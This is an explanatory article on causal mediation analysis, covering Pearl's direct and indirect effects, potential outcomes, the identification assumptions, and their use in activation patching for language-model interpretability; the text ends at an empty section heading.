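# Causal mediation analysis in neural network interpretability

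## What does mediation analysis ask, and what can be a mediator in a language model?

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. It developed in epidemiology and the social sciences, where researchers typically study the effect of a drug or policy on people. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to language models, which are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. In this setting, the intermediate variables are the network's internal parts.

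Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the question with a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease, either by itself or by making the drug work better or worse. If a trial finds that treated patients recover more often than untreated ones, the question is how much of the gain comes through the aspirin. The answer matters to the manufacturer because it may be able to reformulate the drug so that it doesn't cause headaches. Patients would then no longer take the extra aspirin, and the trial alone isn't enough to determine whether the drug would still work.

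The two routes can also have opposite effects. Pearl's other medical case is a birth-control pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill's overall effect could be near zero even if it directly causes thrombosis.

In the vocabulary of the field the drug is the *treatment*, aspirin intake is the *mediator* and recovery is the *outcome*. A *causal graph* is a diagram of which variable acts on which. Here one arrow runs from drug to aspirin, one from aspirin to recovery, and one straight from drug to recovery, for everything the drug does by other means. (The headache sits on the arrow from drug to aspirin. One could give it a node of its own, but nothing in the example depends on that.)

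To state the question exactly, statisticians use *potential outcomes*: the values the outcome would take for one unit, here one patient, under a stated setting of treatment and mediator. Write 1 for taking the drug and 0 for not taking it. M(1) is the amount of aspirin this patient would take with the drug, and M(0) the amount without it. Y(1, M(1)) is then how the patient fares with the drug when nobody interferes with the aspirin, and Y(0, M(0)) is how the same patient fares without the drug. The difference is the *total effect*:

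total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

A doctor sees only one of those two values for a given patient, which is why trials randomise and compare averages. The notation can also express combinations that an ordinary trial never produces, such as Y(1, M(0)), the result when a patient takes the drug but their aspirin is held at the level they would have chosen without it. The natural direct and indirect effects, Pearl's way of dividing up the total effect, rely on such combinations.

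In linear path analysis, an older method, a researcher fits one equation for the mediator, M = aT, and one for the outcome, Y = cT + bM, where T is the treatment. The direct path contributes c, the path through the mediator contributes ab, and the two sum to the total effect. This works as long as the equations are linear. If T is a drug, M is aspirin, and the drug works better with aspirin, the outcome equation gains a term dTM. The drug's effect at a fixed aspirin level m is then c + dm, so it depends on the level chosen. The total effect is c + ab + ad, and the last term belongs to neither path alone. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. For him, a and d are 1 while b and c are 0, so multiplying coefficients gives zero along both paths even though the drug cures him.

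Language models are full of nonlinear steps, so anyone who wants to do mediation analysis on one needs the version with potential outcomes.

### The transformer as a causal graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this architecture in a way that suits causal analysis, and many later papers follow them. The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an *embedding*, a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position, and from there on the layers only ever add to it. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). With h for the residual stream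 coming into a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added so far.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, extracts a vector from each, and adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are summed. An *MLP layer* works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. (A *neuron* is one entry of the wider vector or, in some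 papers, one entry of a layer's output.) After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the final token into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, as described in *VISIT* (2023), a study of information flow in such models. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many interpretability studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

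A *forward pass*, one run of the model from tokens to probabilities, computes every number by a fixed formula from numbers it has already computed. Drawing an arrow for each dependence gives a causal graph, in which later layers depend on earlier ones and later positions on earlier positions, never the reverse. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the strong claim that the computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output. Epidemiologists have to argue for the arrows they draw, whereas a neural network's arrows are specified in its code. But there are so many arrows that the hard part is finding the few nodes that matter for a given behaviour.

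Anything in that graph between input and output can serve as a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias, compares a single neuron to the aspirin, because the input influences the neuron and the neuron influences the output. The prompt corresponds to the patient, an edit to the prompt to the drug, and a number computed from the output probabilities to recovery.

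The mediator can also be a head, a whole layer, the residual stream at one token, or any group of these, and the choice changes the shape of the graph. If the mediator is the entire residual stream between two layers, at every position, all of the effect trivially runs through it, because the later layers have no other input. If the mediator is a single head, much of the effect bypasses it, because the stream carries the output of earlier layers around the head and the layer's other heads run in parallel. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the architecture guarantees such a bypass for every component. A head is therefore like the aspirin, with one path through it and another around it.

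### Activation patching in three runs

To measure what a mediator does, researchers set it to a value it would not have taken on the current input. *Activation patching* does this by copying in the mediator's *activation*, the numbers it computes, from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If the behaviour of interest is that the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", that prompt is the *clean* prompt and the Louvre prompt is the *corrupted* one. A convenient outcome to measure is the *logit difference*, the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". The researcher then runs the model three times.

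1. In the clean run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt. The researcher saves its activations and records the outcome.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Louvre prompt, and the researcher records the outcome again.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Louvre prompt once more, but when the computation reaches the chosen activation (the output of the MLP in layer 6 at the landmark's last token, for instance) the researcher overwrites it with the value from the clean run. The rest of the forward pass continues from there.

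To invent some numbers, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. One activation has then undone three quarters of the change. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses this fraction at every layer and token position:

restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. To compare components, the researcher repeats the patched run for each one. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so comparing them all takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair.

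The steps above describe *denoising*, which copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. *Noising* does the reverse. The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the Louvre prompt, and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the clean prompt as treatment 1 and the corrupted prompt as treatment 0. With this coding, each of these runs yields a potential outcome.

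| Run | Prompt | Source of the mediator's value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Colosseum | Colosseum | Y(1, M(1)) |
| Corrupted | Louvre | Louvre | Y(0, M(0)) |
| Denoising | Louvre | Colosseum | Y(0, M(1)) |
| Noising | Colosseum | Louvre | Y(1, M(0)) |

Comparing the clean and corrupted runs gives the total effect. The denoising and noising runs give the mixed quantities, which combine the input from one run with the mediator's value from the other. A drug trial cannot measure these for any one patient, but on a language model each takes only one extra run.

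Heimersheim and Nanda take a successful denoising patch as evidence that the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a successful noising patch as evidence that the activation is necessary for it. They also warn that the two tests are not mirror images. Pearl's patient illustrates the difference. If he takes the aspirin without the drug, which corresponds to denoising, he stays ill, so the aspirin looks irrelevant. If he takes the drug without the aspirin, which corresponds to noising, the entire cure disappears.

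The treatment in a patching experiment is the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the patch tests. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre changes the landmark but not the language or the request for a location. To find where the model represents the language of the prompt, Heimersheim and Nanda would instead patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro". To find what selects the attribute, they would keep the Colosseum in both prompts and ask for its city in one and its country in the other. Patching will not detect a component that computes the same thing on both prompts, even if the answer depends on it. The output of a late layer, copied from the clean run, also reflects the clean values of all the layers before it, so patching it can restore the answer even when the important computation happened in an earlier layer.

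Researchers also call the technique interchange intervention or causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using "causal tracing" as a general name because it also refers to a version that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

### What probing classifiers leave open

Before mediation analysis was applied to language models, *probing classifiers* were a popular way to study their internals. A researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each with a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activation contains information about that property.

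Finding a property with a probe is like finding aspirin in the blood of treated patients in the drug trial. It supports the arrow from drug to aspirin, but not the arrow from aspirin to recovery. Similarly, the later layers may never use what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues add that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Hewitt and Liang proposed a partial remedy for the noise problem in 2019, which is to train the same probe on random labels as well and count only the accuracy it achieves beyond that baseline. But even a probe that passes this check provides no evidence about whether the mediator affects the output.

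Behavioural tests, in which researchers feed a model constructed sentences and score its predictions, have the opposite limitation. They measure what the model does but, as Vig and colleagues observe, typically don't link its predictions to anything inside it. Mediation analysis appealed to them because it examines both the internal component and the output.

Other researchers used the probes themselves to intervene on models, with mixed results for probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several such attempts. Giulianelli and colleagues used a trained probe's gradients to alter a model's internal states, checked how the model's performance changed, and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and removed the information they found, such as parts of speech or syntactic dependencies, from the activations.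 They concluded that probes do not always identify features the model uses. However, if removing information has no effect, the model may still use that information, because it may also hold it elsewhere.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal interventions can then confirm or refute. Probes are still easier to apply because they need only labelled examples, whereas causal methods need more specialised data, such as pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one respect.

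## How are direct and indirect effects defined, and when do they add up?

Around 1990, epidemiologists most commonly estimated a direct effect by adjusting for the intermediate variable. To find out whether smoking causes heart attacks by any route other than high blood pressure, for example, a researcher would compare smokers and non-smokers with the same blood pressure. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that this method can give biased answers. It used potential outcomes to define what it called the *pure direct effect*, which *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) applies to the smoking case. For one person, this effect is the difference between their outcome as a smoker whose blood pressure has stayed at its non-smoking level and their outcome as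 a non-smoker, or Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

Pearl adopted this definition in 2001 but renamed it the *natural direct effect*, a term many later authors use. He also wanted a matching definition of the indirect effect, although in his book the year before he had treated that concept as having no operational meaning. This was difficult because researchers usually thought of a direct effect as whatever remains when they hold the mediator fixed, and that approach can't isolate an indirect effect.

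### Fixing the mediator

Suppose a doctor gives every patient the same dose of aspirin, m, whether or not they take the drug. The *controlled direct effect* is the difference the drug then makes:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, describe a case where officials would want this number. A city runs a campaign to prevent childhood burns that works partly because parents turn down their water heaters. A new ordinance will soon limit heaters to 120°F. To decide whether the campaign is still worth running, officials need its effect with the heater temperature fixed at the new limit.

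The controlled direct effect can depend on the level at which the mediator is fixed. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only with the drug and needs both to recover. If recovery is scored as 1 and continued illness as 0, the drug's controlled direct effect is 0 with no aspirin and 1 with one dose.

There is no controlled indirect effect to go with it. Fixing the aspirin blocks the route through the aspirin, so any effect that remains must be direct. To isolate the indirect effect, a researcher would have to block the direct route instead, but that route is a single arrow from drug to recovery with no variable on it to fix. Fixing the aspirin blocks the wrong route, and fixing the drug means that there is no longer a change whose effects one could trace. (If the graph did include a variable on the direct route, one could fix that, but then the arrow would no longer be a single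 arrow.)

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't generally give the indirect effect either. Suppose a patient takes aspirin every day, with or without the drug, and the drug again works only with aspirin. The total effect is 1 and the controlled direct effect at zero aspirin is 0, so the remainder is 1. But none of that effect is indirect, because the drug didn't change his aspirin intake.

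### Letting the mediator take its natural value

Pearl's solution was the natural direct effect, which holds the mediator, aspirin, at the level each patient would take without the drug, rather than at a chosen level. Pearl's patient would take none, and the drug does nothing for him without aspirin, so his natural direct effect is zero.

For any one patient, the natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect with aspirin held at that patient's own M(0). In a population the two effects differ, because people vary in how much aspirin they would take without the drug. The manufacturer wants to sell a version of the drug that doesn't cause headaches. Some buyers will still take aspirin for headaches from other causes, and the drug may work better or worse for them than for everyone else. No single value of m describes these buyers, so Pearl argues that the manufacturer needs the average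 natural direct effect. He also points out that the new formula would remove the drug's influence on headaches and leave all other influences in place, rather than set anyone's headache to zero.

We isolate the indirect effect similarly, by withholding the drug but giving the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken with it. The treatment stays at 0, so the direct route transmits no change, and any change in his health must come from the aspirin. That change is the *pure indirect effect*, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is also zero for Pearl's patient.

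In Pearl's other example, sex discrimination in hiring, the applicant's sex is the treatment, qualifications are the mediator and the hiring decision is the outcome. A US appeals court ruled in 1996 that the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's sex had been different and "everything else had been the same". With men as the reference, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though they came from women. The pure indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men. A policymaker could use this kind of indirect effect to predict the disparity that would remain if employers were banned from asking about sex and had no other way of finding out.

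One could also ask how much the extra aspirin contributes while the patient is taking the drug. That is the *total indirect effect*, another of Robins and Greenland's terms. The difference between the total and pure indirect effects is the *mediated interaction*. Together with the natural direct effect, this makes four quantities:

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

pure indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

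total indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

mediated interaction = total indirect effect − pure indirect effect

Each of these effects is a difference between outcomes for a single unit, and researchers average the differences over patients or prompts. When the units are people, researchers can't compute the effects from data without further assumptions.

### Two routes to the same total

Consider a made-up system with a treatment T that is either 0 or 1. The mediator copies the treatment, so M = T, and the outcome is

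Y = 10T + 5M + 20TM

It helps to imagine two switches, one for the treatment as it acts directly on the outcome and one for the treatment as it acts on the mediator. Normally they move together. The four potential outcomes are what happens when they can move separately:

| | Mediator at M(0) = 0 | Mediator at M(1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Treatment 1 | 10 | 35 |

The total effect is the change from the top left corner to the bottom right, which is 35. There are two ways to get there, moving one switch at a time. If the direct switch moves first, the outcome rises by 10 (the natural direct effect) and then by 25 (the total indirect effect). If the mediator's switch moves first, the outcome rises by 5 (the pure indirect effect) and then by 30. In Robins and Greenland's terminology, this last step is the *total direct effect*, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)).

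The same argument works for any system. To derive the first route in general, add and subtract Y(1, M(0)) in the definition of the total effect:

total effect = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

= total indirect effect + natural direct effect

This is true whatever the equations look like. The only requirement is that setting the mediator to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, a condition that Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, call composition. Since the total indirect effect is by definition the pure one plus the mediated interaction, it follows that

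total effect = natural direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

In the example, the total effect of 35 is the sum of three parts, 10 + 5 + 20. VanderWeele (2013) proposed this three-part split in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*. The natural direct and pure indirect effects each measure the effect of changing one switch alone from the reference state, and their sum equals the total effect only if the interaction is zero.

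Substituting the definitions gives the interaction in terms of the four corners:

mediated interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses this form and interprets it as the change in the treatment's direct effect when the mediator moves from M(0) to M(1). In the example, the direct effect rises from 10 to 30.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose a second patient, like Pearl's, takes aspirin only if treated, but either the drug or the aspirin alone is enough to cure him.

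| Case | Total | Natural direct | Pure indirect | Mediated interaction | Total indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 10T + 5M + 20TM | 35 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Pearl's patient (needs both) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second patient (needs either) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For Pearl's patient, the natural direct and pure indirect effects add up to less than the total effect, and for the second patient they add up to more. According to Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, statistical analyses often treat the interaction as a nuisance, although it can carry important clinical information. For Pearl's patient, the interaction accounts for the entire cure. Such a case is biologically plausible. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates certain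 proteins and then attacks the disease together with them, though neither the drug nor the proteins have any effect alone.

### When the interaction disappears

To see where the interaction comes from, return to the path-analysis equations with a product term, but let the patient take some aspirin, k, even without the drug:

M = k + aT

Y = cT + bM + dTM

Working out the four corners gives a natural direct effect of c + dk, a pure indirect effect of ab and a mediated interaction of ad. The total indirect effect is therefore ab + ad. Without the product term, d is zero, so the mediated interaction is zero and both indirect effects equal ab, as in traditional path analysis. The mediated interaction is also zero if a is zero, but then the treatment doesn't change the mediator and both indirect effects are zero.

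The term dk is also an interaction, but it isn't mediated, because the aspirin that changes the drug's effect is aspirin the patient would have taken anyway. VanderWeele later separated this term too, which gives a four-part split. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains that the natural direct effect then divides into a controlled direct effect, with the mediator fixed at a chosen level, and a *reference interaction*, the change in the treatment's effect when the mediator moves from that level to M(0). If the chosen level is zero aspirin, the two parts are c and dk. Choosing a different level would change how the natural direct effect divides, but not the mediated interaction.

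The direct and indirect effects can add up to the total effect even when the outcome is not linear in the treatment or the mediator. If the outcome is any function of the treatment plus any function of the mediator, a given change in the mediator changes the outcome by the same amount under both treatments, so the interaction is zero.

Whether this holds can depend on the scale of the outcome. Suppose the drug doubles some quantity and the aspirin triples it, from a starting value of 1. The drug alone gives 2, the aspirin alone gives 3, and both give 6. In differences, the total effect is 5, of which 1 is natural direct, 2 is pure indirect and 2 is interaction. On a log scale there is no interaction, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The two-step route also works for ratios. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the natural direct ratio times the total indirect ratio always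 equals the total ratio, which here is 2 × 3 = 6.

Averages can also hide an interaction. If half of a group is like Pearl's patient and half is like the second patient, the average total effect is 1, and the average natural direct and pure indirect effects are each 0.5. The averages add up, even though the effects don't add up for anyone in the group. An average interaction of zero, over patients or prompts, is therefore weak evidence that the two routes operate independently.

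### One name for two indirect effects

"Natural indirect effect" can mean either the pure or the total indirect effect. Pearl defines it as the pure indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and Vig and colleagues followed him. VanderWeele uses the term for the total indirect effect. His 2013 paper splits what researchers often take to be the indirect effect into a pure indirect effect and an interaction, which add up to the total indirect effect.

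Steen and Vansteelandt also define the natural indirect effect as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), but say that they are adopting Pearl's terminology. Their usage matches Pearl's for the direct effect, which he took from Robins and Greenland and renamed, but not for the indirect effect, which he defines with the treatment held at its reference value.

In the system with a total effect of 35, a researcher using Pearl's definition would report that 5/35 of the effect, or about 14%, goes through the mediator, while one using VanderWeele's would report 25/35, or about 71%. Both would be correct, and both could call their result the natural indirect effect as a share of the total. The terms "pure indirect effect" and "total indirect effect" are less ambiguous.

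Schuler and colleagues use subscripts to avoid the problem. They distinguish two natural direct effects and two natural indirect effects, one for each value of the variable that stays fixed, and pair them so that each pair sums to the total effect. They observe that methodological papers tend to present either both pairs or, without saying why, only the natural direct effect with the total indirect effect.

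Pearl's and VanderWeele's definitions are nevertheless closely related, because exchanging the treatment and the reference turns one into the other. Suppose that taking the drug is now the reference and stopping it is the treatment. Pearl's definition says to keep the patient at the reference and move only the mediator, so it compares Y(1, M(0)) with Y(1, M(1)):

pure indirect effect after the exchange = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = −(total indirect effect before it)

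In the numerical example, the indirect effect of the reverse change is 10 − 35 = −25. Pearl states as a theorem that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus this reverse indirect effect, which here gives 10 − (−25) = 35. He admits that this looks strange, but in a linear model, reversing the change only reverses the sign of each effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

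In a drug trial, the obvious reference is not taking the drug. In other cases the choice is fairly arbitrary. Suppose an employer hires men according to their qualifications and never hires women. If men are the reference, there is a pure indirect effect whenever the difference in qualifications would change who gets hired. If women are the reference, the effect is zero, because no qualification would get a woman hired. A pair of prompts is more like the hiring case, since neither prompt is an obvious reference. With the clean prompt as treatment 1, denoising measures the pure indirect effect (the patched result minus the corrupted one), while noising measures the total indirect effect (the clean result minus the patched one). Calling the corrupted prompt the treatment instead swaps the two names and reverses the signs, but doesn't change the model's outputs.

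Schuler and colleagues relay advice from Nguyen and colleagues on which pair of effects to report. If the question is whether the mediator carries any of the effect, Nguyen and colleagues suggest the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect, which counts the interaction as mediated. If the question is whether the treatment also acts in some other way, they suggest the total direct effect, which counts the interaction as direct, and the pure indirect effect. They recommend reporting both pairs when the researcher has no preference between the two questions.

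This is sensible, but the advice for the first question can fail when the interaction is negative. The patient who needs only one of the two remedies has a total indirect effect of zero, so the suggested pair would attribute none of the cure to the aspirin, even though it would have cured him by itself. His pure indirect effect is 1. Pearl's patient has a pure indirect effect of zero and a total indirect effect of 1. A researcher who doesn't know in advance which kind of patient or network component they are studying needs both indirect effects.

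## What must be assumed to estimate these effects in people?

Suppose the drug manufacturer runs a perfect trial, in which patients are randomly assigned to get the drug or not and everyone complies. The researchers observe M(1) and Y(1, M(1)) in the treated group and M(0) and Y(0, M(0)) in the untreated group, which is enough to estimate the average total effect. The pure indirect effect also requires Y(0, M(1)), the outcome if a patient did not get the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have with it. The researchers cannot observe this value in either group, because they have to give a patient the drug to learn how much aspirin the patient takes with it, and the patient is then no longer untreated.

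Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that researchers would have to test the same people twice. They would record each patient's aspirin intake with the drug, return the patient to exactly their earlier state, and then withhold the drug while giving them the recorded dose of aspirin. This is rarely possible, because a patient who has recovered can't usually become ill again in the same way. Researchers therefore have to work out the average of Y(0, M(1)) from patients in whom they can't observe it. Proving that the available data suffice for this, under stated assumptions, is called *identification*.

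### The assumptions and the mediation formula

Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, sort the assumptions into three kinds: consistency, positivity and conditional independence.

*Consistency* links potential outcomes to observed ones. If a patient receives treatment t and takes an amount m of aspirin, their observed outcome is Y(t, m) and their observed aspirin intake is M(t). This assumption can fail with a vaccine, for example, because one person's outcome also depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated, so "the outcome with the vaccine" isn't a single value.

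*Positivity* means that the data contain the comparisons the researcher needs. Write T for the treatment a patient actually receives and C for the background characteristics the researcher has measured, such as age and severity of illness. Within every group that shares the same C, some patients must receive each treatment, and the relevant aspirin levels must occur under each:

P(T = t | C) > 0 and P(M = m | T = t, C) > 0

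Researchers can check positivity in their data. They generally can't check the remaining assumptions, which concern confounders (common causes of two variables). For instance, severe illness may lead patients to take more aspirin and also make them less likely to recover. In the conditions below, ⊥ means "is independent of", and "| C" means "among people with the same C".

- No confounding of treatment and outcome: Y(t, m) ⊥ T | C
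- No confounding of treatment and mediator: M(t) ⊥ T | C
- No confounding of mediator and outcome: Y(t, m) ⊥ M | T = t, C
- Cross-world independence: Y(t, m) ⊥ M(t′) | C, where t and t′ are different treatments

Randomising the drug guarantees the two conditions on treatment. It doesn't rule out confounding of mediator and outcome, because patients still choose how much aspirin to take. The researcher therefore has to measure severity and anything else that affects both. A further condition, cross-world independence, requires that among patients with the same background, the amount of aspirin someone would take with the drug gives no information about how they would fare without the drug at any given aspirin dose.

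With these assumptions, one can compute the average of Y(0, M(1)) in three steps. Leaving out C for the moment, and writing E for an average:

E[Y(0, M(1))] = Σₘ E[Y(0, m) | M(1) = m] · P(M(1) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y(0, m)] · P(M(1) = m)

= Σₘ E[Y | T = 0, M = m] · P(M = m | T = 1)

The first line splits patients by how much aspirin they would take with the drug. The second uses cross-world independence to drop the condition M(1) = m. The third replaces potential outcomes with observed quantities, using the other assumptions. With background characteristics, the researcher does the same calculation within each group and averages over the groups:

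E[Y(t, M(t′))] = Σ_c Σₘ E[Y | T = t, M = m, C = c] · P(M = m | T = t′, C = c) · P(C = c)

This is the *mediation formula*, which Pearl derived in 2001. It combines outcomes from one treatment group with the distribution of the mediator in the other.

To invent an example, suppose 20% of untreated patients and 60% of treated patients take aspirin, and the recovery rates are as follows:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
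|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Treated | 50% | 80% |

Overall, 32% of untreated patients and 68% of treated patients recover, so the total effect is 36 percentage points. To estimate Y(0, M(1)), the formula weights the untreated recovery rates by the treated group's aspirin use: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 36%. The pure indirect effect is therefore 36% − 32% = 4 points. The same method gives 56% for Y(1, M(0)), so the natural direct effect is 24 points and the total indirect effect is 12.

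### Three populations that every trial confuses

Randomising the aspirin as well as the drug still isn't enough to estimate these effects, although it would remove any ordinary confounding between aspirin and recovery.

In a hypothetical population, nobody takes aspirin without the drug, so M(0) = 0 for everyone, and nobody recovers without either remedy, so Y(0, 0) = 0. The drug cures everyone who takes it, with or without aspirin. Half of the patients would take aspirin if given the drug, so M(1) = 1 for them. Aspirin alone would cure half of the patients, so Y(0, 1) = 1 for them. The two halves may or may not be the same patients.

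| How the two halves overlap | Share with both M(1) = 1 and Y(0, 1) = 1 | Pure indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| They are the same people | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| They are opposite people | 0 | 0 |
| They are unrelated | 1/4 | 0.25 |

A trial that assigns only the drug gives the same results in all three populations. Half of the treated patients take aspirin and all of them recover, while no untreated patient takes aspirin or recovers. A trial that assigns both remedies at random also gives the same results in all three. The recovery rate is 0% with neither remedy, 50% with aspirin alone, and 100% with the drug. More patients or more trials of this kind wouldn't distinguish the populations, because we can't observe both M(1) and Y(0, 1) in the same patient.

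The mediation formula gives 0.25 in every case. Untreated patients never choose aspirin here, so positivity fails in the trial of the drug alone, and the researcher has to take the 50% from the trial that assigns both. The 0.25 is correct only if the two halves are unrelated, which is the cross-world independence assumption. Steen and Vansteelandt describe this assumption as the missing link between the two experiments. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can guarantee it.

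Without the assumption, the data still limit the possible answers. Two groups that each make up half of a population can overlap by anything from none of the population to half of it, so the pure indirect effect must lie between 0 and 0.5. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives general bounds of this kind for the natural direct effect when the mediator and outcome are both binary. Unlike confidence intervals, these bounds wouldn't narrow with a larger sample.

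### When the treatment affects a confounder

Cross-world independence usually fails if the treatment changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a programme for people with bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. It first teaches them to manage their symptoms and later helps them use medical services. If the mediator is how well they use those services and the outcome is quality of life, symptom management is a confounder because it affects both, and the programme changes it.

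Y(1, M(0)) depends on two values of this variable, L, for the same person. The direct effect on quality of life includes L(1), the person's symptom management with the programme, while M(0) depends on L(0), their symptom management without it. The two values are related, because someone who manages well without help will probably also manage well with it. Measuring L doesn't show how they are related, because we can observe only one of the two values for each person. L is known as a recanting witness in the literature on path-specific effects.

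Researchers can sometimes get around this by assuming more about the equations. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) explains that in a linear model without interactions, the treatment changes L by the same amount for everyone, so L(0) determines L(1). The paper also cites Robins and Greenland's result that if the treatment's direct effect on each individual is the same at every level of the mediator, the natural direct effect equals the controlled direct effect and no cross-world assumption is necessary. But this rules out the interactions that made the potential-outcome definitions necessary.

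### Does a causal graph imply cross-world independence?

Suppose there is no such L, and a researcher draws a graph with arrows from treatment to mediator, mediator to outcome, and treatment to outcome. Whether this graph implies cross-world independence depends on how one interprets causal graphs.

Pearl treats a causal graph as a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation has an error term that stands for all the causes the graph leaves out, and the error terms are independent of one another. A person's error terms are the same whichever treatment they get, so M(1) varies between people only through the mediator's error term, and Y(0, m) only through the outcome's. The two are therefore independent. Robins's 1986 model is weaker. Under it, we can assume that Y(t, m) is independent of M(t), because both belong to a world with treatment t, but not that Y(t, m) is independent of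 M(t′). The same graph and data then give only bounds on the effects.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser mention an argument for the stronger model, which is that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies only the weaker one. They respond with a hypothetical case involving treatment for river blindness. Andrews and Didelez give a similar but easier-to-follow case about knee surgery.

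In the knee example, surgery is the treatment, walking speed the mediator and quality of life the outcome. Suppose a gene variant damages the knee joint and impairs healing. In people who don't have surgery, the variant affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. In people who have surgery, the artificial joint removes the variant's effect on walking, but those with the variant scar more, which lowers their quality of life. So the variant doesn't confound walking speed and quality of life in either group. But it affects both M(0), walking speed without surgery, and Y(1, m), quality of life with surgery at a given walking speed. Cross-world independence therefore fails, even though every condition that a trial could check holds. Andrews and Didelez acknowledge that nobody has found a gene variant with exactly these properties.

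To see how much this matters, they calculated the formula's error for 327,680 combinations of parameters. With a yes-or-no outcome and medically plausible parameters, the error never exceeded about 0.04 in probability, but that can still be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true natural direct effect was −0.055, the formula gave −0.017, and the bounds ran from −0.424 to 0.566.

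I find the river-blindness and knee cases convincing evidence that the weaker model can describe a real process, but they depend on a factor that switches roles when the treatment changes. Most applied work considers only the more familiar problem of a treatment that affects a confounder. For example, Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, equate cross-world independence with the absence of such a confounder. Andrews and Didelez warn that this is valid only under Pearl's model. In practice, many researchers don't address this dispute. Of the 174 studies that Rijnhart and colleagues reviewed, 123 used traditional mediation methods, and most didn't test how sensitive their results were to unmeasured confounders.

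### Changing the question

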